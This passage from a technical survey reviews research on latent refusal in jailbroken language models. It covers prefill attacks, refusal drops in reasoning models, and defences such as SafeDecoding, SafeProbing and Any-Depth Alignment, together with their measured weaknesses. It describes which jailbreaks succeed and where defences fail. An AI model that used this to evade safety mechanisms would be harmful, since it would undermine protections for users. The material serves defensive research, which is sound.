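About 70 per cent of the improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen came without any coupling. Coupling improved both models further, which supports the idea of a missing link between harm and refusal. The evidence about the answer in particular is weaker, because adding answer coupling to prompt coupling left Llama's average unchanged and made Qwen's slightly worse. Answer coupling did reduce over-refusal. With both couplings, the models refused 3.5 and 2.6 per cent of the harmless but alarming requests in the XSTest benchmark, compared with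 23.9 and 33.9 per cent after training on written refusals alone.

CodeAttack's score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. This fits the team's explanation that the training strengthens a signal the model already has but cannot create one. The reduction was larger on Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.688 to 0.242. The team did not test attackers who knew about the coupling, but it found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with roughly 160 harmful examples.

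### Restoring refusal after a forced opening

A more direct test is to strengthen the harmfulness signal while the model is answering and see whether it refuses. Kwon (2026) did this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, using a prefill attack that forces every answer to begin "Sure, here is". Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, mostly used Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, and repeated the main experiments on Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters).

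The prefill attack cut Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent. Of 48 sampled answers without a refusal, 45 contained coherent harmful content. A probe at the last prompt token still gave the answered requests an average harmfulness score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Since a prefill cannot change activations at the prompt, this score shows only that the model represented the requests as harmful before it processed the prefill.

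With a weaker prefill, "I understand you're asking", the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The harmfulness score predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. Neither the length of the request nor its number of alarming words predicted this better than chance. The strength of the harmfulness signal may therefore matter when the prefill leaves the outcome uncertain.

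Kwon next added the harmfulness direction to the activations at the answer tokens, including the forced opening. At layer 12, this restored refusal on 48 per cent of harmful requests. Random directions of the same length restored it on 14 per cent on average, with individual directions ranging from 0 to 60 per cent. The difference of 34 percentage points is a better estimate of the harmfulness direction's effect than the full 48 per cent. When the harmfulness direction was computed from separate prompts, it restored refusal on 42 per cent of requests, compared with 13 per cent for random directions.

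The effect depended on where Kwon added the direction within the forced opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the first half of this stretch restored 42 per cent of refusals, about as many as adding it throughout, while adding it to the second half restored only 6 per cent, even at double strength. The first half included only about seven generated tokens after the forced opening, so the result cannot show what would happen hundreds of tokens into an answer. Adding the direction near the end of such a short stretch also leaves little room for a refusal to appear.

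In another test, Kwon left the forced opening unchanged and added the direction only at tokens the model had generated, which restored at most 3 per cent of refusals. The forced tokens apparently have to change too, because later tokens still draw on them. The method also worked less well after longer openings. It restored 86 per cent of refusals after the single word "Sure", but no more than 12 per cent after an opening that promised a detailed step-by-step guide.

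### Transplanting a refusing state

Kwon obtained a larger effect by using the difference between the model's average state over early answer tokens when it refused a plain request and its average state over the same tokens when the prefill made it comply. Adding this difference to the early part of jailbroken answers restored refusal on 74 per cent of 100 harmful requests not used to compute it, while a random vector of the same length restored none. In Phi-3-mini, adding the difference restored refusal on 69 per cent.

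This vector raised refusals only from 12 to 18 per cent on harmless requests with the same forced opening. The small increase suggests that the vector does not work only by inserting a refusal, although it comes from a model that is writing one. The outcome therefore depended on something about the harmful request that was still available to the model. This is better evidence of latent refusal than a restored refusal alone, but it comes from averages over small models and a single type of attack.

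Kwon found that some apparently stronger results had nothing to do with harm. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average taken from harmful prompts restored refusal in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, but an average taken from harmless prompts had the same effect. Both averages came from the end of the prompt, where a model is about to begin its answer, so either may have caused the model to start again without the forced opening.

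A second check is also relevant to the readings in HARC. Kwon measured the activation's projection onto the harmfulness direction at the start of the answer. It was 2.80 without an attack, 0.22 with the prefill, and −0.82 when the answer was forced to begin "Here's a fun fact:", so the reading largely reflected the words at that position. A high or low projection during an answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the model recognises harm, unless researchers also compare it with other text in the same position.

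### Active suppression or ordinary continuation

A prefill could work because it suppresses the model's refusal or because language models tend to continue whatever text they receive. To separate these explanations, Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and answers with harmful procedures fell from 51 to 18 per cent. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect, and neither did stopping later tokens from attending to the prefill.

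Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful answers from 64 to 25 per cent, while the control left them at 64 per cent. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking reduced them from 68 to 30 per cent, and the control reduced them to 66 per cent. A forced opening thus keeps a harmful answer going even without safety training. This suggests that the attack relies mainly on ordinary text continuation, as did Qi and colleagues' forced apology, which made a base model refuse.

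Safety training changes what the model is likely to write when the opening loses its influence. In the chat model, 24 per cent of the probability that blocking removed from the compliant continuation went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3 per cent in the base model. Kwon could not determine whether this small difference comes from a refusal mechanism that the prefill had suppressed or from a learned habit of refusing when no other continuation is likely.

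The larger chat model showed less sign of refusal. Qwen2.5 7B refused 24 per cent of harmful requests even with the prefill. Blocking early attention to the prefill eliminated answers with harmful procedures but did not increase refusals. Weakening a jailbreak's influence can therefore stop a harmful answer without producing a refusal, and counting only refusals would miss this benefit.

### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

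Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a defender many more activations to read before the user receives harmful instructions. Several open reasoning models also answer plain harmful requests fairly often, so researchers can study how refusal fails without using a jailbreak. The results of these studies suggest where refusal is vulnerable, but they may not carry over to attacks that disguise the request.

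Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse, and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose gradually, levelled off, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. The team calls this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

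The probe's high scores during the reasoning may not represent an inclination to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained it on harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that the model had answered, so the probe could have learned to recognise harmful topics instead. They also trained it only on the last token before the answer. At earlier tokens it may detect something different, which could explain part of the cliff.

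To find the cause of the drop, the team estimated how much each attention head's output raised or lowered the probe's score at the end of the reasoning. A small proportion of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Setting the output of 3 per cent of heads to zero cut attack success on the JailbreakBench requests from about 31 to 32 per cent to below 10 per cent. This is causal evidence that information reaching the final tokens affects refusal. However, the team reports no comparison with randomly chosen heads. It also warns that removing many heads can garble the text, and a safety classifier may count a garbled answer as safe.

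The team then used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, reduced attack success on JailbreakBench to 5.0 per cent in one model and 3.0 per cent in another. Training on the full set reduced it to 2.5 and 1.0 per cent. A small amount of training thus fixed much of the problem, which is consistent with the models already having some capacity to refuse. Without a comparison with 700 randomly chosen examples, the result is only weak evidence that the drop identified the most useful ones.

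### Which part of the reasoning decides

Reasoning well before the last tokens may affect whether the model refuses. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the cliff became smaller and refusals increased. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested the influence of the reasoning without using a probe. They generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. Compliance varied much less among answers that shared a chain than among answers that shared only the prompt.

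They then looked for the sentences that determined whether the model complied. They kept the first sentence of a chain, let the model write the rest ten times, and scored the answers for compliance. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then three, and so on. If the ten scores agree once a certain sentence is included, the outcome is largely fixed by that point.

A Llama 8B model was trained to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. When it continued several times from the same first sentence, its answers often agreed on whether to refuse or comply. For one request about identity theft, an opening that began "Okay, so someone is asking me" led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while an opening about "trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. The two openings had similar effects on a Qwen model also trained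 to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Both openings mention the crime, so recognising the topic was evidently not enough to make these models refuse.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, settled on whether to refuse more gradually as it reasoned. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the cause of the contrast is uncertain. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, so the experiment shows that a single sentence can determine whether a model refuses, but not how often this happens.

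### A drop at the first reasoning token

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places the failure even earlier. The study compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, measuring both along refusal directions extracted from the chat models. The reasoning models stayed partly in line with the chat models while reading harmful prompts, but their refusal signal dropped sharply at the first token they generated.

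To quantify the drop, the team measured how much the gap between the two models widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one, relative to the average size of the readings. It widened by 189 per cent for the Llama 8B pair, 100 per cent for the Qwen 14B pair and only 20 per cent for the Qwen 7B pair.

The words at that position may explain much of this difference. Chat models often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry", while these reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. Kwon's test with harmless openings shows that such wording can strongly affect a reading. The distilled Llama also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests. A low refusal signal at the first token therefore does not by itself mean the model will comply.

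Changing the first token nevertheless had a large effect. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", attack success on a set of plain harmful requests fell from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the distilled Llama 8B and from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the distilled Qwen 7B. Adding the refusal direction at that token reduced attack success to 7.4 and 15.0 per cent, respectively. The start of the reasoning can therefore determine the outcome, but beginning with "Safety" might reduce attack success even if the model had no suppressed refusal signal.

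The team also trained a single artificial token, called SafeToken, which is placed at the start of the reasoning. It cut attack success on the same requests to 2.2 per cent in the Llama model and 4.8 per cent in the Qwen model. A similar token trained for the beginning of the prompt gave no protection. SafeToken was less effective against jailbreaks, leaving attack success at 23 to 25 per cent on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. The team suggests that these prompts interfere with the model's ability to recognise harm, in which case strengthening refusal at the first token comes too late. In the Qwen model, SafeToken also raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 13.2 to 37.2 per cent.

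Yang et al. and Yin et al. studied some of the same distilled models, but one team found the main drop in the refusal signal at the beginning of the reasoning and the other found it at the end. They may disagree because they measured refusal differently. A probe that partly detects harmful topics would give high scores while a model reasons about a harmful request, even if activation along a refusal direction taken from a chat model had already fallen. Each team changed the outcome by intervening at the position it had identified, so refusal in these models probably does not fail at one token. A defender who reads or changes activations at a single position would need to test that choice on each model.

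## Reweighting the next token toward refusal

A defender can also change the probabilities used to pick the next token, without changing the activations. If a jailbroken model still gives refusal words a fairly high probability, raising that probability further may be enough to make the model refuse.

### How SafeDecoding works

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, first examined token probabilities under attack. When they added an optimised suffix to a harmful request, the chat model Vicuna 7B strongly favoured "Sure" as its first word, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open refusals, were still among the top candidates. The team took this as a sign that the model has some awareness of the attack. This is weak evidence, because "I" and "As" can also open a helpful answer. Showing a leaning toward refusal would require comparing the ranks of these words after harmful and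 harmless requests.

SafeDecoding uses a second model, called the expert, to decide which tokens to favour. To make the expert, the team gave the original model 36 undisguised harmful requests, collected up to two refusals of each, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those refusals. This took less than a minute. Training on the model's own refusals keeps the expert's likely first words close to the original's.

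Both models then rank the possible next tokens. The software takes the top k tokens from each ranking, making k just large enough for the two lists to share at least five tokens, and discards the rest. Each shared token gets a new score:

p = p_base + α(p_expert − p_base)

Setting α to 0 gives the original model's probability and setting it to 1 gives the expert's. Xu and colleagues used 3, which exaggerates the difference between the models.

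Suppose, for simplicity, that only two candidates remain:

| Token | Base | Expert | Score with α = 3 | After clipping and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 + 3 × (−0.40) = −0.30 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 + 3 × 0.35 = 1.10 | 1 |

A probability cannot be negative, so the last column sets the negative score to zero and rescales the scores to add up to one. Xu and colleagues specify only the rescaling. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions softmax as an option. Softmax exponentiates the scores before rescaling them and would give "I" a probability of about 0.80. The choice makes no difference if the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

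In this example, "I" gets the higher score although both models give "Sure" a higher probability. With α at 3, the score equals 3p_expert − 2p_base, so "I" overtakes "Sure" when the lead of "Sure" is more than a third smaller in the expert than in the base model. The same arithmetic applies to harmless requests, where an expert slightly too prone to refusal can cause a refusal that neither model would have produced alone.

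SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest alone. Xu and colleagues chose this limit to reduce computation and avoid excessive caution. The method relies on Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

### Original results and later tests

Without a defence, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna 40 to 100 per cent of the time. SafeDecoding reduced this to between 0 and 9 per cent. Llama 2 7B already resisted most of the attacks, and with SafeDecoding none succeeded more than 4 per cent of the time. On Vicuna, the expert alone let through 18 per cent of PAIR attacks, compared with 4 per cent for SafeDecoding, and was much less helpful on ordinary tasks.

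These rates count any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a failed attack. That can overstate the protection, because 31 of 250 responses in one check refused at first and then complied. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 to 5, and these ratings also showed an improvement on Vicuna. On another model, Guanaco, the role-play attack DeepInception had a 2 per cent success rate under SafeDecoding, but the model's answers averaged 2.54 for harm.

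SafeDecoding gave much less protection in later tests. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own defence, SafeProbing, which checks the answer during generation. They trained new experts with the original scripts, kept the default settings and judged the answers with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Across seven jailbreaks, SafeDecoding raised the average defence success rate from 31.0 to 32.7 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3 to 19.3 per cent on Mistral 7B.

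One attack, IFSJ, accounts for much of the poor result on Qwen. It fills the prompt with examples of compliance and inserts the model's own control tokens. Qwen resisted it 93.8 per cent of the time without a defence but only 67.5 per cent with SafeDecoding. Across the other six attacks, SafeDecoding raised Qwen's average resistance rate from 20.5 to 26.9 per cent, so most attempts still succeeded.

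Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, obtained a better result with SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut the average attack success rate from 34.0 to 17.6 per cent across nine attacks on 50 harmful requests. However, simply reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly cut the rate to 6.4 per cent.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attacks that appear in more than one of these studies, without and with SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues tested the first two models; Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the next two; and Mia and colleagues tested the last.

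| Model | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 88 → 0 | 88 → 4 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 → 0 | 18 → 4 | 10 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 → 81 | 51 → 40 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 89 → 84 | 67 → 61 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 28 | 22 → 16 | 42 → 44 |

### Why the protection shrank

Newer attacks explain only part of the decline. Several of the seven jailbreaks in the Qwen and Mistral test appeared after SafeDecoding or at about the same time, but AutoDAN and PAIR were also in SafeDecoding's original test. SafeDecoding had stopped DeepInception completely on Vicuna but had no effect against it on Llama 3.1. However, each team prepared its own attack prompts, so attacks with the same name may differ in strength.

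The way the teams judged answers probably also contributes, because a safety classifier can catch an answer that apologises and then complies. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because GPT-4.1's ratings of a sample of the Qwen answers also showed little improvement. The average harm rating under the ReNeLLM attack fell only from 4.74 to 4.72.

A two-token window may be too short for attacks that disguise the task. In one ReNeLLM example, the prompt asks the model to improve a table, and the answer opens with a harmless sentence about clarity before giving the hacking instructions. Xu and colleagues tested longer windows on Vicuna and found little benefit beyond two tokens. Nobody repeated that experiment in the later tests, so this explanation remains untested for newer attacks and models.

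The expert may be weak. Neither later study measured how well its experts refused on their own, but the results on undisguised requests give some indirect evidence. With SafeDecoding, Mistral gave safe answers to only 63.3 per cent of plain AdvBench requests, up from 44.4 per cent. The original study found a similar problem with Dolphin, which its developer had deliberately left uncensored and which still complied with 66 per cent of such requests. Vicuna, by contrast, refused 92 per cent of them even without SafeDecoding. These results fit the argument in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) that the method needs a model that is already quite safe.

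That cannot explain the result on Qwen, which gave safe answers to 99.6 per cent of plain AdvBench requests without any defence. There the expert may have failed to recognise disguised requests, since its training contained only plain ones. The formula does not protect against such a failure. *CoGate* (2026), a study of secure code generation, points out that the difference between an expert's probabilities and a base model's does not show whether the expert is confident. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 changes the score by the same amount as a rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

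Models that reason before answering pose another difficulty, because their first two tokens may belong to the reasoning rather than the answer. When Mia and colleagues applied SafeDecoding to Qwen3.5 4B, the average length of the model's reasoning fell from 1,020 tokens to 11, but it gave no fewer harmful answers to plain requests.

### Reweighting at every step

If harm becomes clear only later in an answer, a defence can keep adjusting the probabilities as the model writes. *Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) does this by rescoring the model's top candidates for the next token at every step. For each candidate, a small network predicts the activation the model would have after adding that token. A classifier trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests scores the predicted activation, and the software uses these scores to choose the token. The method reads activations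 but changes only the choice of token.

Zeng and colleagues describe the method as favouring less harmful tokens, but their formula picks the candidate with the highest score, and harmful requests score high. This may work because, in their pilot experiment, the words of a refusal to a harmful request scored closer to the harmful side than the words of a compliant answer. Chua and colleagues found the same pattern in HARC, where refusals lay further along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers. The classifier may therefore be detecting that the model is refusing a harmful request, rather than detecting harmful text.

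On undisguised harmful requests from three benchmarks, this approach reduced average compliance from 42.3 to 5.3 per cent for Vicuna 7B and from 28.0 to 1.3 per cent for Vicuna 13B. With SafeDecoding, compliance was 7.0 and 2.0 per cent respectively. The main comparison did not include jailbreaks. In one example, the model was asked how best to steal a car and began as if to answer, then called the idea "not advisable" and suggested legal alternatives. The method can fail if no refusal word is among the top candidates.

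SafeDecoding keeps only tokens that appear in both models' top-ranked lists, so it can discard refusal words to which the original model assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues address this problem differently, by switching to the union of the two lists when an attack seems likely. This keeps the expert's refusal words available however low the original model ranks them.

The expert in this method can be much smaller than the model it protects. In one test, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, guided a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Wang and colleagues had trained the small model to refuse even after a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues had done. It drafts several tokens at a time, and the large model evaluates them in parallel. The software then calculates the share of drafted tokens that the combined probabilities accept:

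match ratio = accepted draft tokens / tokens in the window

If two of seven tokens pass, the ratio is 0.29. Harmless requests tend to give high ratios because both models favour helpful responses, whereas a prefill attack gives low ratios because the small model favours refusal. The software switches to the union of the candidate lists when the ratio is low and back to shared candidates when it is high.

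The switch matters because a fixed formula worked poorly with such a small expert. A low α did not protect against a 20-token prefill, while a high one made the large model worse at mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues report that switching let the large model recover from harmful openings while remaining helpful. On Vicuna, it protected better than fine-tuning the large model directly. The refusals still come from an expert trained to produce them, so they do not show that the large model had a latent refusal.

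Other methods obtain the safety signal without a separate expert. ShieldHead, as described in *TrajGuard* (2026), adds a small component that scores each candidate for risk and removes the riskiest. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that need no training. ROSE runs the same model with a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, then penalises the tokens that this prompt makes more likely. DeAL looks several tokens ahead and adds a safety score to each candidate's log-probability. Looking ahead could help when a harmless opening leads to harmful instructions.

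### Tracking refusal in the token scores

Reweighting can only work well if the defender knows when refusal words are strong enough to amplify. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a diagnostic for this called Temporal Logit Observability. It reads logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and needs no access to activations. One list contains 21 compliant words and phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and another contains 26 associated with refusal, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". At each step t, the software averages the ten highest token scores from each list and subtracts:

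margin(t) = mean compliance score − mean refusal score

If the averages are 4.0 and 5.5, the margin is −1.5, so refusal words have the higher average. The crossing time is the first generated token at which the margin falls below zero.

The team tested three attacks on four models, using 60 harmful requests for each combination. Crossing time distinguished successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.784, only slightly better than the 0.748 from checking for refusal phrases. Its AUROC ranged from 0.987 for suffix attacks on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.519, barely above guessing, for suffix attacks on Qwen2.5 7B.

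Refusal words can overtake compliant words partway through a harmful answer, as they did at token 42 in one successful attack on Mistral. But compliant words started ahead and refusal words then led on average during the answer in only 7.7 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 40.0 per cent of failed ones. If latent refusal is common in jailbroken models, it seldom shows up as a sustained lead for refusal words.

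Park and colleagues also compared the margin with the refusal direction in the models' activations. The two moved together as expected in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. The relationship was strong on Llama and moderate on Mistral and Gemma, but it reversed on Qwen under two of the three attacks. The word lists may suit some models better than others.

The diagnostic can also show differences between models that attack success rates don't. To compare models, the team placed the average margin of successful attacks on a scale where 0 is the average for all harmful requests and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same attack format. DeepInception had similar success rates on Llama (55.0 per cent) and Qwen (58.3 per cent), but during the answer, successful attacks scored 0.84 on Llama and 0.31 on Qwen. A defence that waits for refusal words to appear may therefore perform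 differently on two models with similar attack success rates.

The team turned the diagnostic into a defence that replaces the answer with a refusal if refusal words have not taken the lead within five tokens. This reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent. It cut DeepInception's success rate on Mistral from 80 per cent to zero, but had no effect on any model against an attack that spreads its manipulation over several messages.

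The rule stopped none of the plain harmless requests, so each of those answers must have had a negative margin at some point in its first five tokens. This is surprising because a helpful answer should have little reason to favour refusal words. A negative margin therefore cannot always mean that the model is leaning toward refusal. This may be because the method splits phrases into individual tokens, so the lists include common fragments that also occur in ordinary answers.

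The rule stopped a far higher share of harmless requests when they were written in the format of an attack, at 46.0 per cent. A stricter version that also checks the margin before the first token reduced this to 12.6 per cent. The diagnostic requires scores for every word on its lists, so an outside auditor cannot use it with a service that reveals only the 20 most likely tokens.

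## Interrupting the answer to test for refusal

Reweighting depends on which words could plausibly come next, and Park and colleagues found that refusal words seldom stay the most likely option for long in a jailbroken answer. A defender can instead change the text that the model is continuing. The software pauses the answer, adds a few words to a copy of it and observes how the model reacts. If the reaction suggests that the answer is harmful, the software stops it. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and resumes the original answer.

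Two defences interrupt the model's answer to test for refusal. SafeProbing adds the start of a disclaimer and measures the probability the model assigns to the rest. Any-Depth Alignment adds a second assistant header, as if the model were about to begin a new answer. Both have a version with extra training and one without. A trained detector may have learned to recognise harmful text from its training examples, so the versions without extra training are better evidence of what the chat model can already detect.

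### A disclaimer as a test

Zhao, Wang and colleagues noticed that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer and then add a warning about it. They took this as a sign that the model registers the harm while writing but continues for the sake of fluent, consistent text. SafeProbing tests for the warning earlier. At a checkpoint, the software appends "Note that this is" to the partial answer and computes the probability of each token in "illegal and unethical". The score is the average negative log-likelihood, or loss:

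loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each probability is conditional on the preceding words, so p₂ is the probability of "and" after "Note that this is illegal". A low loss means the disclaimer is a likely continuation. If the loss falls below 2.0 at any checkpoint, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

The following probabilities are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

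| Token | Probability after harmful text | −ln p | Probability after harmless text | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "illegal" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| "and" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| "unethical" | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Average | | 0.71 | | 4.47 |

The software would halt the first answer and let the second continue. Most of the difference comes from "illegal", since the other two words are fairly natural after it. If "and" and "unethical" each have a probability of 50 per cent, the loss drops below 2.0 once the probability of "illegal" exceeds about 1 per cent. A model can therefore trigger the defence even when it is very unlikely to write the disclaimer on its own.

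The loss also depends on the phrase's wording. For Qwen2.5 7B under the AutoDAN attack, the lowest loss during an answer averaged 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". These phrases describe the same answers about equally well, so the loss partly measures how natural a phrase sounds. The other phrases might still work with their own thresholds, but the team did not report the losses for those phrases on harmless answers.

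### Detection without extra training

The table shows the average defence success rate, in per cent, across three jailbreaks. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of attack strategies, DRA disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, and ReNeLLM hides the request in another task.

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.6 | 10.5 |
| Untrained, threshold 1.0 | 75.1 | 69.5 |
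| Untrained, threshold 1.5 | 84.7 | 80.4 |
| Untrained, threshold 2.0 | 90.3 | 87.4 |
| Untrained, threshold 2.5 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Trained, threshold 2.0 | 93.1 | 97.8 |

Most of the protection is available without training. A single threshold can hold very little information about what harmful text looks like, so the signal must come from the chat model itself. Zhao and colleagues chose 2.0 because it separated harmful from harmless answers by the original Qwen, and it also worked on Mistral. On Qwen, training mainly reduced false alarms. The untrained version matched the trained one at a threshold of 2.5, but it flagged 38 harmless XSTest prompts instead of 18.

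The signal is weaker in some other models. The team tested five models on another set of harmful requests, using four attacks. With a threshold of 2.0, the untrained version had a defence success rate of at least 88 per cent against every attack on Qwen2.5 and Mistral. On the other three models, its success rate was at least 89 per cent against three of the attacks, but against the fourth, DRA, it was only 48 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, 50 per cent on Qwen3 8B and 55 per cent on GLM-4 9B. Training raised the DRA figures to 75, 69 and 61 per cent respectively.

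A poorly chosen threshold may explain part of the weakness on Llama. The untrained detector flagged only five harmless XSTest prompts there, so a higher threshold might have caught more attacks while keeping the number of harmless prompts flagged acceptable.

The untrained signal also appeared in three models that accept images. The lowest loss during an answer averaged between 0.71 and 1.74 under attacks that used images, depending on the model and the attack, compared with 3.70 to 5.93 for harmless inputs.

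### Training the disclaimer

To separate the losses further, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on 900 labelled answers. They took 600 from SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks answers as harmful or harmless, and added 200 ordinary answers and 100 refusals, all labelled harmless. The refusals are useful because a detector might otherwise mistake a refusal for harmful text, as the overlap in HARC suggests.

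During training, the software appends the whole disclaimer to each answer and converts its loss L into a score:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(βL))

The score is 1 when the loss is zero and approaches 0 as the loss grows. Training reduces the squared difference between this score and the label, which is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. With β at 0.5, the value used for Qwen, losses of 0.71 and 4.47 give scores of 0.82 and 0.19. The curve flattens at high losses, so further training has little effect on the scores of answers that already look clearly harmless. The model is also trained in the usual way on another 100 ordinary examples to help prevent overfitting.

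The fine-tuned copy only runs the checks. The original model writes the answer, so the fine-tuning cannot change the text of an answer that passes every check.

Across seven jailbreaks, the trained version raised the average defence success rate from 31.0 to 95.1 per cent on Qwen and from 12.3 to 98.2 per cent on Mistral. Its weakest results were 87.9 per cent against ReNeLLM on Qwen and 94.4 per cent against PAIR on Mistral. A simpler defence, which asks the model whether its own answer is harmful, averaged 80.1 per cent on Qwen and 93.6 per cent on Mistral. Asking the model directly therefore detects much of what SafeProbing detects, at least on Mistral. None of the seven attacks was designed to defeat the disclaimer test.

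### When to check

Checking during the answer can make a large difference. The table shows the trained version's defence success rate (%) when it checks only the finished answer or a random share of the generation steps.

| Model and attack | No defence | End only | 5% of steps | 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7 | 28.8 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, ReNeLLM | 20.4 | 33.1 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
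| Qwen, DRA | 5.6 | 61.5 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| Mistral, AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2 | 86.9 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Mistral, ReNeLLM | 0.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Mistral, DRA | 15.6 | 91.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Two of Qwen's answers show how a final check can fail. In a guide to identity theft, the loss was 4.37 after the introduction and 0.16 after the first harmful instructions. It rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people from such crimes. The other answer filled in a table about hacking databases. Its loss was 8.63 after the opening sentence, 4.14 after the table's title, 0.37 partway through the instructions, and 6.49 at the end.

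The loss rose again while the harmful instructions were still in the model's context, so it does not reflect the whole answer up to that point. The word "this" in "Note that this is" most naturally refers to the text just before it, so a reassuring conclusion can hide earlier harmful text from the test. The loss was also high after the table's title, which openly named the hacking task. This suggests that the test responds mainly to the harmful instructions themselves.

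Final checks worked much better on Mistral, for reasons the team does not explain. Mistral's answers may less often end with harmless remarks.

Checking 5 per cent of steps means about 15 checks in a 300-token answer, with an average gap of 20 tokens. A short harmful passage could fall between two checks, and a user who receives the answer as it is generated may see some of that passage before the software reacts. More frequent checks reduce this risk but create more chances for a false alarm, because a single low loss stops the answer.

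*SafeSpec* (2026) describes an alternative to ending with a fixed refusal. The system returns to an earlier point in the answer, inserts a prompt to reconsider the user's intent, and samples several continuations to find the safest. This could preserve some harmless answers that a fixed refusal would cut off.

### Starting the answer again

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model would refuse if it could start its answer again, whereas SafeProbing tests whether it would describe its text as harmful. Refusals come mainly at the start of an answer, just after the assistant header, so inserting the header again partway through a harmful answer gives the model a second chance to refuse. The model did not refuse the first time, but its context now includes the harmful text as well as the request.

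This extra evidence matters when a jailbreak disguises the request. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read the last prompt token. They detected plain harmful requests well but missed a substantial share of the same requests when they were placed inside jailbreak templates.

Any-Depth Alignment has two variants:

- The rethinking variant inserts the header at regular intervals and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the answer. This variant needs no training.
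- The linear-probe variant inserts the header but generates nothing. It reads the activation of one header token at one layer, such as the word "assistant" at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and a logistic regression classifies the answer as harmful or harmless.

To train the probe, the team collected 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful answers and cut them off at 500 tokens. They inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 activations. Training leaves the chat model's weights unchanged but uses far more labelled data than SafeProbing does.

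### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

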